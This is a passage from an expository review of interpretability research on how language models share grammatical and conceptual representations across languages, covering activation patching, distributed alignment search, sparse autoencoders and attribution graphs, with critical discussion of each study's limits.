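Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Gemma 2B, a small decoder from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of English sentences that differed only in the subject's number, so "has" was correct with "executive" and "have" with "executives". A relative clause separated the subject from the verb. They copied the output of one component at a time from the model's run on one sentence into its run on the other, and measured the change in the gap between the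 two verbs' scores.

The information starts at the subject, and by layer 13 attention has carried it to the last word before the verb, where the model makes its prediction. Each layer's attention has several *heads*, each of which computes its own weights and adds its own vector to the hidden state. Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied principal component analysis to the vectors it adds and found that the first component clearly separated singular subjects from plural ones, so the head encodes the subject's number along a single direction.

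The small networks that follow attention in layers 13 to 17 use this signal to adjust the scores of verbs. In layer 13, neuron 2069 makes most of this adjustment. The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A positive value raises the scores of "are" and "were", and a negative value raises those of "is", "has" and "was". Negative values also raise the scores of some plural verbs in other languages, such as Italian *sembrano* ("they seem"), so the neuron does not separate singular from plural perfectly.

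Spanish sentences gave almost the same results. L13H7 again carried the subject's number, and a head in layer 17 that made the correct verb less likely in English did so in Spanish too. The main difference was that the small network in layer 17 contributed more. One of its neurons responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

To test whether the model uses the English direction for Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a multiple of the first component from the English sentences to the output of L13H7 in Spanish sentences. This made the model prefer the plural verb, on average, after a singular subject. Subtracting the same vector after a plural subject made it prefer the singular.

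The push seems to have changed little except number, though a large enough push could disrupt any model. In one example, the most likely next words included *es* and *era* ("is" and "was") before the change, and *son* and *eran* ("are" and "were") after it. Common words such as *de* and *en* stayed near the top.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in two related models, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the preference after plural Spanish subjects but only weakened it after singular ones. They caution that other families of models may work differently, and that English and Spanish are too similar to represent languages in general.

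### Distributed alignment search

Ferrando and Costa-jussà first located an important head and then looked for a direction in its output. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a direction by testing how well changes along it control the model's predictions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS as an alternative to searching for individual neurons that match a property. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, which means that DAS copies the part of a hidden state along a learned direction instead of copying particular neurons.

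Let *b* be a hidden state from "the man near the cabinet", and *s* the hidden state at the same place in "the men near the cabinet". If *u* is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction, DAS replaces *b* with

*b* + (*u·s* − *u·b*) *u*

The new hidden state has the same position along *u* as *s*, and is otherwise identical to *b*. Gradient descent adjusts *u* so that this replacement makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". DAS can also learn several directions at once, but using a single direction is the strictest version.

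Suppose hidden states have two entries and DAS, trained on English sentences, finds that number lies along the first, so *u* = (1, 0). In Spanish, *gato* might be at (−3, −5) and *gatos* at (3, −4). The replacement changes only the first entry of *gato*, moving it to (3, −5). If the model encodes Spanish number along the first entry too, it should now choose a plural verb. If Spanish number lay along the second entry instead, *gato* and *gatos* would have the same first entry and the replacement would do nothing.

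DAS trains *u* to change the output, so a direction that works in the training language is weak evidence by itself. The direction may also be less abstract than it seems. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes a network that judged whether one word's meaning entails another's. DAS found what looked like a perfect representation of entailment, but it could be broken down into representations of the individual words. A direction that switches "is" to "are" could likewise depend on particular words instead of number, so experiments with DAS need controls for this.

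### Three constructions in fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to test transfer between languages in four decoders. Two of them, mGPT and tiny-aya-base, are designed to be multilingual. The other two, Llama-3.2-1b and Llama-3.2-3b, are general-purpose models that can handle many languages. The study covers fifteen languages and three constructions, although not every language has every construction:

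| Construction | Example in English | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement between subject and verb | The man / men near the cabinet **is / are** | 12 |
| Gender of a pronoun | James / Mary lied because **he / she** | 13 |
| Missing object of an embedded question | I know that / what she saw **the / .** | 7 |

In the third construction, "saw" in "I know that she saw" still needs an object, so a word like "the" should follow. In "I know what she saw", "what" is already the object, so the sentence can end.

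Boguraev and colleagues learned one direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence, training each for 100 steps. They tested each direction on 100 new sentence pairs in the same language and on pairs in the other languages. Their score is higher when an intervention makes the word that fits the source sentence more likely and the word that fits the original sentence less likely.

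The researchers compared transfer between languages with two controls, in which a good direction should have little effect. The first used the same sentences but measured the effect on irrelevant words such as "dog" and "give". The second applied a direction learned for one construction to another, such as a number direction to the gender of pronouns. In every model, and for all three constructions, directions transferred significantly better between languages than to either control.

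The sentences came from templates, so a direction might have captured the link between translated words, such as "is" and Italian *è*. Boguraev and colleagues checked this with verbs that had not appeared in training. For example, they tested whether a direction learned from "is" and "are" could also control "has" and "have". Number directions again transferred much better than both controls. For the missing-object construction, most results were not significantly better than those with irrelevant words, perhaps because there were only seven languages. They could not run the test for gender, since few languages have suitable alternatives to "he" and "she".

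The evidence is thus strongest for number, and it greatly extends the result in Gemma. However, all 12 languages in the number experiment are Indo-European, and six of them are Romance. Korean, Japanese and Chinese appear only in the gender experiment.

The experiments show that a feature can control a choice, but they don't show how the model makes that choice. Arabic, for instance, has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural. Boguraev and colleagues note that transfer from English to Arabic might reveal a problem with the dual, but DAS would not show how the model represents it.

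### Attention heads in 29 languages

A model could also use the same components in two languages without using the same direction. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads in six decoders from five model families, using 29 languages. The prompts resemble entries in a grammar book, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", followed by the verb form. They were translated for the other languages.

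Gidi and colleagues ran each model on a prompt with one pronoun, such as "I", and replaced the output of one head with that head's output from a prompt with another pronoun, such as "he". Each head's score is the share of the original preference for the correct ending that the replacement restores. The scores for all the heads form a map of which heads matter in that language. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the maps of each pair of languages, ignoring whether a head helped or hindered the correct form.

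Among the languages that mark person and number on the verb, the mean correlation was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 (changing "they" to "we") to 0.69 (changing "I" to singular "you"). Correlations also varied widely between pairs of languages, so the overlap is far from complete.

Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't change the verb in these contexts. Swedish *talar*, for instance, means both "speak" and "speaks". Gidi and colleagues could still compare these languages with the others by measuring how much each head raised the score of the correct form, which doesn't require a competing form. The maps for these four languages were much less similar to those of the languages with verb endings. Three of the four are Germanic, so a language can be closely related to German or English without the model relying on the same heads for it.

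English changes the verb only in the third person singular. Its maps were more similar to those of languages with richer verb endings when the prompts involved a change between "speak" and "speaks" than when the form stayed the same. All six models showed this shift, although its size varied. The amount of English in the training data cannot explain the difference, since both contexts are in English. The difference suggests that models rely on similar heads when they have to make similar grammatical choices.

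Gidi and colleagues also measured how much attention the important heads give to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Heads that were important in two languages divided their attention in similar ways, with a mean similarity of 0.93. The comparison is coarse because it uses only three categories and most attention falls on the rest of the prompt in every group of languages.

Overlap between the heads used in different languages is weaker evidence of a shared representation than transfer of a direction between languages. A head can carry many kinds of information, and it could write number along one direction in Spanish and another in Finnish. The prompts may also increase the overlap, since they share an unusual format and name the task explicitly. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the heads might differ in ordinary sentences. They also left out the small networks, which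 read the number signal in Gemma 2B.

### Typological distance

Typological distance is an obvious candidate for predicting how much two languages share grammatical mechanisms. Boguraev and colleagues calculated it from *lang2vec*, a database that represents each language as a list of syntactic properties. In a regression covering all four models, transfer fell significantly as distance grew, for every construction and at every position they tested. They had expected smaller models to share more, but model size had no significant effect of its own. In larger models, distance mattered slightly more for some positions in the two agreement constructions.

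The regression can't show that grammar itself is responsible. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share more tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to separate these correlated measures. They did find transfer above the controls between languages with different scripts, so overlapping tokens cannot be the only cause.

Typological distance also predicts how many individual units languages share. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) defines a unit as one entry of a hidden state, much like a neuron in the study of mBERT and XGLM. For each grammatical phenomenon, the researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In English, different types of agreement, such as those in "the cats drink" and "these cats", shared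 more units with each other than with other phenomena.

In the multilingual decoder Gemma-3-4B, units for agreement in English and Russian overlapped by 10.0% on average, and those for English and Chinese by 2.2%. Two random selections of 1% of units would overlap by 1%, so the figure for Chinese is only slightly above chance. For subject-verb agreement in number, overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. Across 57 languages with complete grammatical data, this overlap was higher for languages with more similar syntax.

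This sample is much larger and more diverse than the one Boguraev and colleagues used, but the evidence is less direct. Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched units off to confirm that they affected grammatical judgements in English. They did not test whether switching off one language's units affects judgements in another. Comparing individual units also has the same weakness as it did in mBERT, because two languages could share a direction without sharing its most active units.

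Rahbar did intervene across languages and found no clear effect of distance. Each of the 17 grammaticality classifiers described earlier gives a direction in the hidden states of XGLM-1.7B, a larger version of the decoder that Mueller and colleagues tested. Rahbar added each language's direction to the model's hidden states in the other languages. On average, this strengthened the preference for grammatical sentences by 2.85 nats more than a random direction of the same size did, which multiplies the odds of the grammatical sentence by about 17. A language's own direction had a larger effect, 6.21 nats.

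Directions from more distant languages seemed to work slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.22. Treating all 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.0006. But each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many results. When Rahbar allowed for this by shuffling whole languages instead of pairs, the *p*-value rose to 0.155.

Boguraev and colleagues partly addressed this problem. Their regression allows some languages to be better sources or targets of transfer than others, but it does not allow distance to matter more for some languages. It may therefore somewhat overstate the significance of their result.

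Rahbar's result doesn't refute that of Boguraev and colleagues either. With only 17 languages, a modest effect could easily go undetected, and the correlation had the expected sign. The interventions also differed, because Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction to control a specific choice, such as "is" or "are", whereas Rahbar's directions separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. It is hard to know what Rahbar's directions represent, since even those from the four languages where the classifier did no better than guessing improved the model's preferences on average.

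The amount of training text might seem a better predictor of transfer than grammar. Boguraev and colleagues expected languages with more text to be good sources of transfer, and those with less text to be good targets. They tested this in mGPT, the only one of their models with public training data, and found little support for it. Languages whose directions transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well, and Boguraev and colleagues call them *hubs*. To measure how much of a hub each language is, they averaged its outgoing and incoming transfer. They then calculated how closely this score was related to the language's average similarity to the rest of the sample, and to its amount of training text:

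| Construction | Correlation with similarity to other languages | Correlation with training text |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Missing object | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Similarity is the better predictor for all three constructions. Training text is only weakly related to two of them, but for gender both correlations are strong. These figures come from just 7 to 13 languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. With seven languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the result for missing objects is borderline. The hubs also depend on which languages are in the sample. Most of the sampled languages are European, so a typical European language is close to many others, an advantage it might lose in a more varied sample.

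## Grammatical features that serve many languages

In distributed alignment search, researchers pick a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are", and the method learns a direction that controls it. A *sparse autoencoder (SAE)* learns thousands of directions from a model's hidden states without grammatical labels or a chosen task. Researchers then search these directions for ones that respond to plurals, past tense or gender, and check whether the same ones respond in other languages.

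The directions are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Changing such a neuron to test its effect on grammar would disturb how the model processes all of these.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

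An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum:

*x* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *ε*(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1, and these vectors are the SAE's *features*. The number *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the *activation* of feature *i*, which measures how strongly the feature is present in this hidden state. The vector *b* is a constant, and *ε*(*x*) is the part of the hidden state that the sum leaves out. The features are the same for every hidden state, and only their activations change. An SAE usually has many more features than the hidden state has entries, but only a few features are active at a time.

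Suppose hidden states have two entries and the SAE has learned three features: plural (1, 0), English (0, 1) and Spanish (0, −1). With *b* at zero, it might rewrite two words like this:

| Word | Hidden state | Plural | English | Spanish | Sum of features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (3.1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0 | (3, 2) | (0.1, 0) |
| gatos | (3.1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | (3, −2) | (0.1, 0) |

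The SAE computes a feature's activation by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a learned vector, adding a learned constant and replacing any negative result with zero. The English feature is inactive for *gatos* because the result is negative and is therefore set to zero.

Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the total activation, and reducing the total keeps most activations at zero. Because a simple penalty on activations makes the reconstruction less accurate, Brinkmann and colleagues used a *gated* SAE, which computes separately which features are active and how strongly. After training, a researcher names a feature by looking at the text that activates it and deciding what it means, such as "plural".

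Unlike an SAE, a structural probe learns from annotated trees and outputs a distance between two words. It may show that "cats" is one link away from "drink", but not that "cats" is plural. An SAE describes one hidden state at a time, so it can detect the plural but not the link. Like the probe's distances, the clusters of subjects and objects in mBERT came from pairs of words.

The penalty on activations influences which features an SAE learns. In the example, a single "English plural" feature at (0.83, 0.55) could rebuild (3, 2) with an activation of 3.6, while the separate plural and English features need activations totaling 5. A large enough SAE might therefore split one shared direction into a version for each language. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite earlier evidence that features change with the size of the SAE. The number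 of shared features found therefore depends partly on the SAE.

### Finding features for grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on two decoders with 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, whereas Aya-23-8B's developers designed it for 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. The study covered all 23. The SAEs were trained on hidden states from the end of layer 16, in the middle of each model. Each SAE had about 33,000 features, eight times the number of entries in a hidden state.

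To find the features that matter for a property such as plural number, the researchers first trained linear classifiers to detect it, with a separate classifier for each property in each language. They took sentences from UD treebanks, which also label words with number, gender, tense and so on, and gave the classifier the sum of the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. They left out properties with labels in fewer than six languages.

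They then ranked the SAE's features by their influence on each classifier. Activation patching from a contrasting sentence could measure this, but it takes a separate run for each of the 33,000 features. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects on the classifier's score together:

estimated effect = slope of the score × (new activation − old activation)

For example, suppose raising the plural feature's activation by 1 raises the score by 0.5. If its activation is 3 in the original sentence and 0 in the contrasting one, the estimated effect of replacing the first activation with the second is 0.5 × (0 − 3) = −1.5. The activations for every feature come from two forward passes, one per sentence, and the slopes, such as the 0.5 here, come from a single backward pass.

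The estimate can be wrong if the slope changes between the old activation and the new one, so Brinkmann and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points between them. In this part of their study the slope should be constant, because the classifier is linear and uses the same layer as the SAE.

Because a few features had most of the influence, the researchers kept the top 32 for each property and language. They measured the overlap between languages by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared on any of the lists. The overlap reached 50% for some properties, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 shared features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

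Some overlap would occur even if the features had little to do with the property, since features that are often active appear on many lists. As a rough estimate of this effect, the sets of multilingual features for two different properties, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by 13.9% on average. Singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6%, which is unsurprising because many words, such as French *il* ("he"), mark both.

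A noun's gender often can't be worked out from its meaning. The word for "table" is feminine in French (*la table*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*). A feature for masculine nouns that serves both languages has to be active for *Tisch* and inactive for *table*, so it must depend on what the model has learned about each language's nouns.

Overlap was higher for properties that occur in many languages, such as number. With a few exceptions, it was about the same in both models. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model with enough training text overall may not need that text to be balanced across languages to develop shared features. Two models are too few to establish this, especially since they differ in more than the balance of languages.

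### What happens when the features are removed

Brinkmann and colleagues next set features to zero and tested the classifiers again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all of these features from Llama lowered the classifiers' performance to an average of 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered performance to 64%, so removing the other three quarters as well made a difference of only three points.

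These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A feature that serves only Spanish and Portuguese would count as multilingual. The ranking that produced the top quarter depended on both how strongly each feature affected the classifiers and how many languages it served, so removing the strongest features would cause a large drop whether or not they were also the most widely shared.

A more serious limitation is that the classifier reads layer 16, the same layer where the researchers removed the features, so the 16 layers after it have no effect on the result. The experiment shows which features the classifiers use, but not whether Llama uses the same features to choose its next word. The paper's project page, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, obscures this distinction by describing the result as a drop in the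 model's own ability to predict grammatical properties. The paper itself is more careful, and mentions that some features with a large effect on a classifier did not have a similar effect on the model's generated text.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured how features affect a model's choice of verb. They used *crosscoders*, which are SAEs that learn a single set of features for several models, in this case the same model at different stages of training. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. One of their three models was a version of the multilingual decoder BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They concluded from the most influential features at each stage that more universal features gradually replace those tied to one language. This supports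 the idea that shared features affect output, although it rests on their interpretation of a small number of features.

### Changing tense, number and gender in translations

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether a shared feature could change what Llama writes. They had it translate simple sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. During each translation, they set one feature, such as the one for past tense, to a multiple of the highest activation they had seen in ordinary text. If that feature controls tense, the translation of "Mary sleeps" should be in the past tense in any of the target languages.

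To score the result, they gave the translation back to the unmodified model and checked whether the classifier for that property gave a different label. They tested 64 examples for each combination of property and language pair, and omitted gender for Turkish, which lacks it.

A single feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, but for some properties it often failed. Side effects on the other properties were generally very rare. These results are better evidence about the model's behaviour than the ablations, because here the classifiers were applied to text that the model produced.

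But the researchers had to choose the features by hand and adjust the strength of the intervention for each property and language. The activations they used were often far higher than any that occur naturally, and the output sometimes degenerated into nonsense, such as one word repeated endlessly. The results show that one direction can control a property in several languages, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses that direction when it translates normally. Distributed alignment search comes closer to testing this because it copies activation values from real sentences.

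### The effect of English training text

The SAEs learned their features from 250 million tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature that is useful only for Turkish if its training data contains hardly any Turkish. It would then have to reconstruct Turkish hidden states from features suited to English, which could make the two languages look more alike than they are.

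To check how much is lost in this way, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model could still predict text. On their scale, 100% means no loss, and 0% means the reconstructions work no better than zeros. The score was 93% for English and French, 90% for German, 85% for Turkish and 81% for Chinese. The features therefore capture most of what the model needs to predict text in these languages. The missing part could still include grammar that English lacks, and Brinkmann and colleagues think the shared concepts are probably biased towards the way English handles them.

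A feature can also work less reliably in some languages than in others. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features of Gemma-3-27B whose automatically written labels describe a meaning. Each feature was active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The rate at which the features failed to activate was up to four times as high for a Serbian translation as for an English paraphrase. It was also up to 1.35 times as high for Serbian in Cyrillic script as for the same text in Latin script, although the two versions correspond letter by letter. These features concern meaning, but a feature for plurals could have the same weakness. Brinkmann and colleagues did not rely on automatic labels and looked at examples from several languages themselves, though only for some of the features.

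### Untrained models and repeated training runs

SAEs can find features that look meaningful even in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia decoders and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored the feature by how well the description predicted where it would be active. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models.

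However, features in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in the later layers. A random network may simply pass on the identity of each token, which an SAE can recover.

This gives some reason to think that Brinkmann and colleagues found more than an artefact. A feature for the token "s" could be mistaken for a plural feature in English, French and Spanish, but it would not work in Arabic or Hebrew, which use other scripts. A feature that works across such languages has to group together tokens that look nothing alike. Brinkmann and colleagues did not run the same analysis on an untrained Llama, which would settle the matter more directly.

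Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the features were random directions that stayed fixed during training. The partly random SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's output, compared with 0.72. In another experiment, the researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of SAE they tested found only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, and the fourth found 43%.

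Their tests of real models included layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the layer Brinkmann and colleagues studied, so the problem is hard to dismiss. But it affects some conclusions more than others. If Llama represents plurals along nearly the same direction in Spanish and Arabic, the features closest to that direction will be the same in both languages, even if the SAE's features are partly random. Overlap between the lists can therefore indicate a shared direction in the model. It is much less certain that any single feature, such as 22860, is a unit the model uses.

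Different training runs also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values between runs. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. SAEs with a penalty on total activation were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. Brinkmann and colleagues used such a penalty in their study of grammar, which may have made their features more stable, but they did not report repeating their analysis with new starting values.

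Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur across runs. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. The features that kept recurring accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct hidden states and predict the next token, and their descriptions more often mentioned phrases and syntactic roles. Those that rarely recurred were weaker and more often responded to fragments of words. Even these fell within roughly the same subspace each time, so the runs may represent the same region using different axes.

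If multilingual models are similar, the influential features for number or tense would probably reappear in a new run, perhaps with some differences. A claim about the subspace a group of features covers is safer than a claim about a single feature.

### Features for a single language

Other studies have used SAEs to look for features specific to one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared ten languages in Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they took its average activation in one language and subtracted its average in the others. In most languages, one feature had a clearly larger difference than the rest.

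They then removed the component of the hidden state along the top two features for a language. This made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected its predictions in others. Some related languages were exceptions. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked feature for French was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it made predictions worse in both languages.

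These features respond to context as well as to individual words. When Deng and colleagues put a Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on that noun, and the Korean feature less active, than when the noun stood alone.

English behaves differently. *LangFIR* (2026) repeated the ablation in Llama 3.1 8B and found that removing the English features had almost no effect in most layers. This may be because the model does not keep English separate from general concepts, which would fit the suspicion that its shared features lean towards English.

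In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) examined about two million features across all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They classed 540 as specific to one of 15 languages and 503 as shared by two or more. Some of the 540 also responded to other languages. For example, one Turkish feature responded to verb endings in Romance languages.

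These results are compatible with those of Brinkmann and colleagues because the two kinds of feature can be active in the same hidden state. In the earlier example, "cats" is the sum of a plural feature and an English feature, and *gatos* is the sum of the same plural feature and a Spanish one. Removing the Spanish feature would harm the model's performance in Spanish without changing how it represents number.

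The search methods also favour different features. Andrylie and colleagues considered only features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature that marks a text as Turkish would easily meet that standard, but one for the past tense probably would not. The figures of 540 and 503 therefore do not measure how much grammar is shared. Brinkmann and colleagues' results do not imply that all grammar is shared either, because even at an overlap of 50%, half of the features on the combined lists were not common to the languages compared.

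*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found a similar mixture for slang and tested it against chance. It listed the 100 features most closely associated with slang in each of three languages: English, Hebrew and Russian. In one layer, 9 features were on all three lists, 32 were on two and 209 were on only one. When the researchers shuffled the labels for slang and literal usage 10,000 times, the average number of features on all three lists was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that features related to toxic language overlap more between similar languages, especially European ones.

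Andrylie and colleagues found that features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while features specific to one language were concentrated in the middle and late layers. Brinkmann and colleagues chose a layer halfway through the model, so they may have found more sharing than they would have in a later layer.

Andrylie and colleagues also suppressed the features shared by all 15 languages, which made the model worse at predicting text in every language. At the strongest setting, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 10% in English and French and by about 26% in Turkish and Bulgarian. They describe the effect as even, though these relative increases were not entirely even.

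## Concepts represented independently of the language

English "small", French *petit* and Chinese 小 have nearly the same meaning. Researchers have used largely the same methods as for grammar to test whether a model represents such a meaning the same way in every language.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a decoder that Anthropic released in 2024, completes *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese translations. The correct answers are "big", *grand* and 大.

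An SAE doesn't show how the features at one layer lead to those at the next. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates the small networks that follow attention. As in an SAE, each feature reads the hidden state at one layer, but it can add a different vector to the output of the small network in that layer and in every later one. The transcoder's prediction of that output at layer *m* is

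*b*ₘ + Σ *f*ᵢ *v*ᵢₘ

where *b*ₘ is a constant, *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and *v*ᵢₘ is the vector that it adds at layer *m*. The sum covers the features of layer *m* and all earlier layers.

After replacing the small networks with the transcoder, researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the final word. They draw the largest contributions as an *attribution graph*. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features. The transcoder does not imitate attention, so researchers keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run.

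The graphs for the three languages are very similar. Features for small size are active on the word "small", and features for opposites are active at the end of the prompt. Together they activate features that promote words for "large". Other features track the language, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in French text. These language features combine with the "large" features to select the word in the right language.

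Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after the researchers removed minor contributions. The model therefore uses many of the same features in all three languages, but their influence differs between languages.

Since the graphs describe an imitation of the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing features in Claude itself:

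| Part of the task | Change | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposite → synonym | End of the prompt, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small → hot | The word "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | One language → another | End of the prompt, first few layers | A word for "large" in the new language |

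The features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence of shared concepts than the overlap in active features, because the same change had a matching effect on the output in each language. However, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the output switched only at about four times normal in all three languages. Brinkmann and colleagues needed similarly unnatural values to change tense and number.

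The graphs also leave out an important step, because the features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing what attention heads attend to, which the transcoder can't represent. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, and report that the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude's representation is multilingual and that English is its default output. The shared features for "large" directly raise the scores of English words, usually by more than they raise the scores of words in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on features specific to one word in one language. The English quotation-mark features work mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English answer.

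### Feature overlap in a larger and a smaller model

Three translations of one sentence are little evidence of how common shared features are. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. They calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

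Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages with a Latin alphabet. According to Anthropic's summary, the shared proportion in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model. This is consistent with larger models sharing more across languages, but a comparison of two models is not enough to establish a trend.

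Overlap also increased with the length of the text, but this could have been an artefact, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to be active, including those unrelated to meaning. To check this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. These are about equally long, so an artefact of length should affect them equally. Overlap was higher for the last sentences than for the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and lower when they were unrelated. The model seems to build a more specific representation of the meaning as it processes the text, and the two languages seem to share more of this representation. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

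### Moving a word from one translation to another

Translation makes it easier to separate a concept from the output language, because a prompt can name a concept in one language and ask for it in another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this to study Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They gave it pairs of prompts like these, each beginning with five example translations:

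- The source prompt asks for the Italian translation of German *Buch* ("book"). The answer is *libro*.
- The target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of French *citron* ("lemon"). The answer is 柠檬.

Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, where the model has to predict the translation. Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden state of this last token from the source run into the target run, at one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

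| Layer of the change | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | *limone* | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | *libro* | Book | Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copied state contains nothing specific to the translation, so the model still answers the target prompt correctly. By layer 12, the last token's hidden state specifies the output language, so copying it changes the output from Chinese to Italian. But the state does not yet contain the concept. Later layers use attention to retrieve "lemon" from the word *citron*, so the model answers "lemon" in Italian. From about layer 17, the copied state also contains "book", and the answer becomes *libro*.

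The output language may come first because the five examples and the label before the last quotation mark are enough to determine it, regardless of which word is to be translated. But Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts in several languages.

These results don't yet show that the concept itself is independent of language. The model could represent *citron* as a specifically French word and use a separate procedure to translate from French to Chinese. With ten languages, it would need 90 such procedures, one for each ordered pair. If concepts were independent of language, the model would need only ten ways of turning them into words, one per language.

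In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues copied the hidden states of *Buch* onto *citron* from a given layer upwards, instead of changing the last token. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". This output, the source concept in the target language, fits either explanation, because the model might have translated from German instead of French.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

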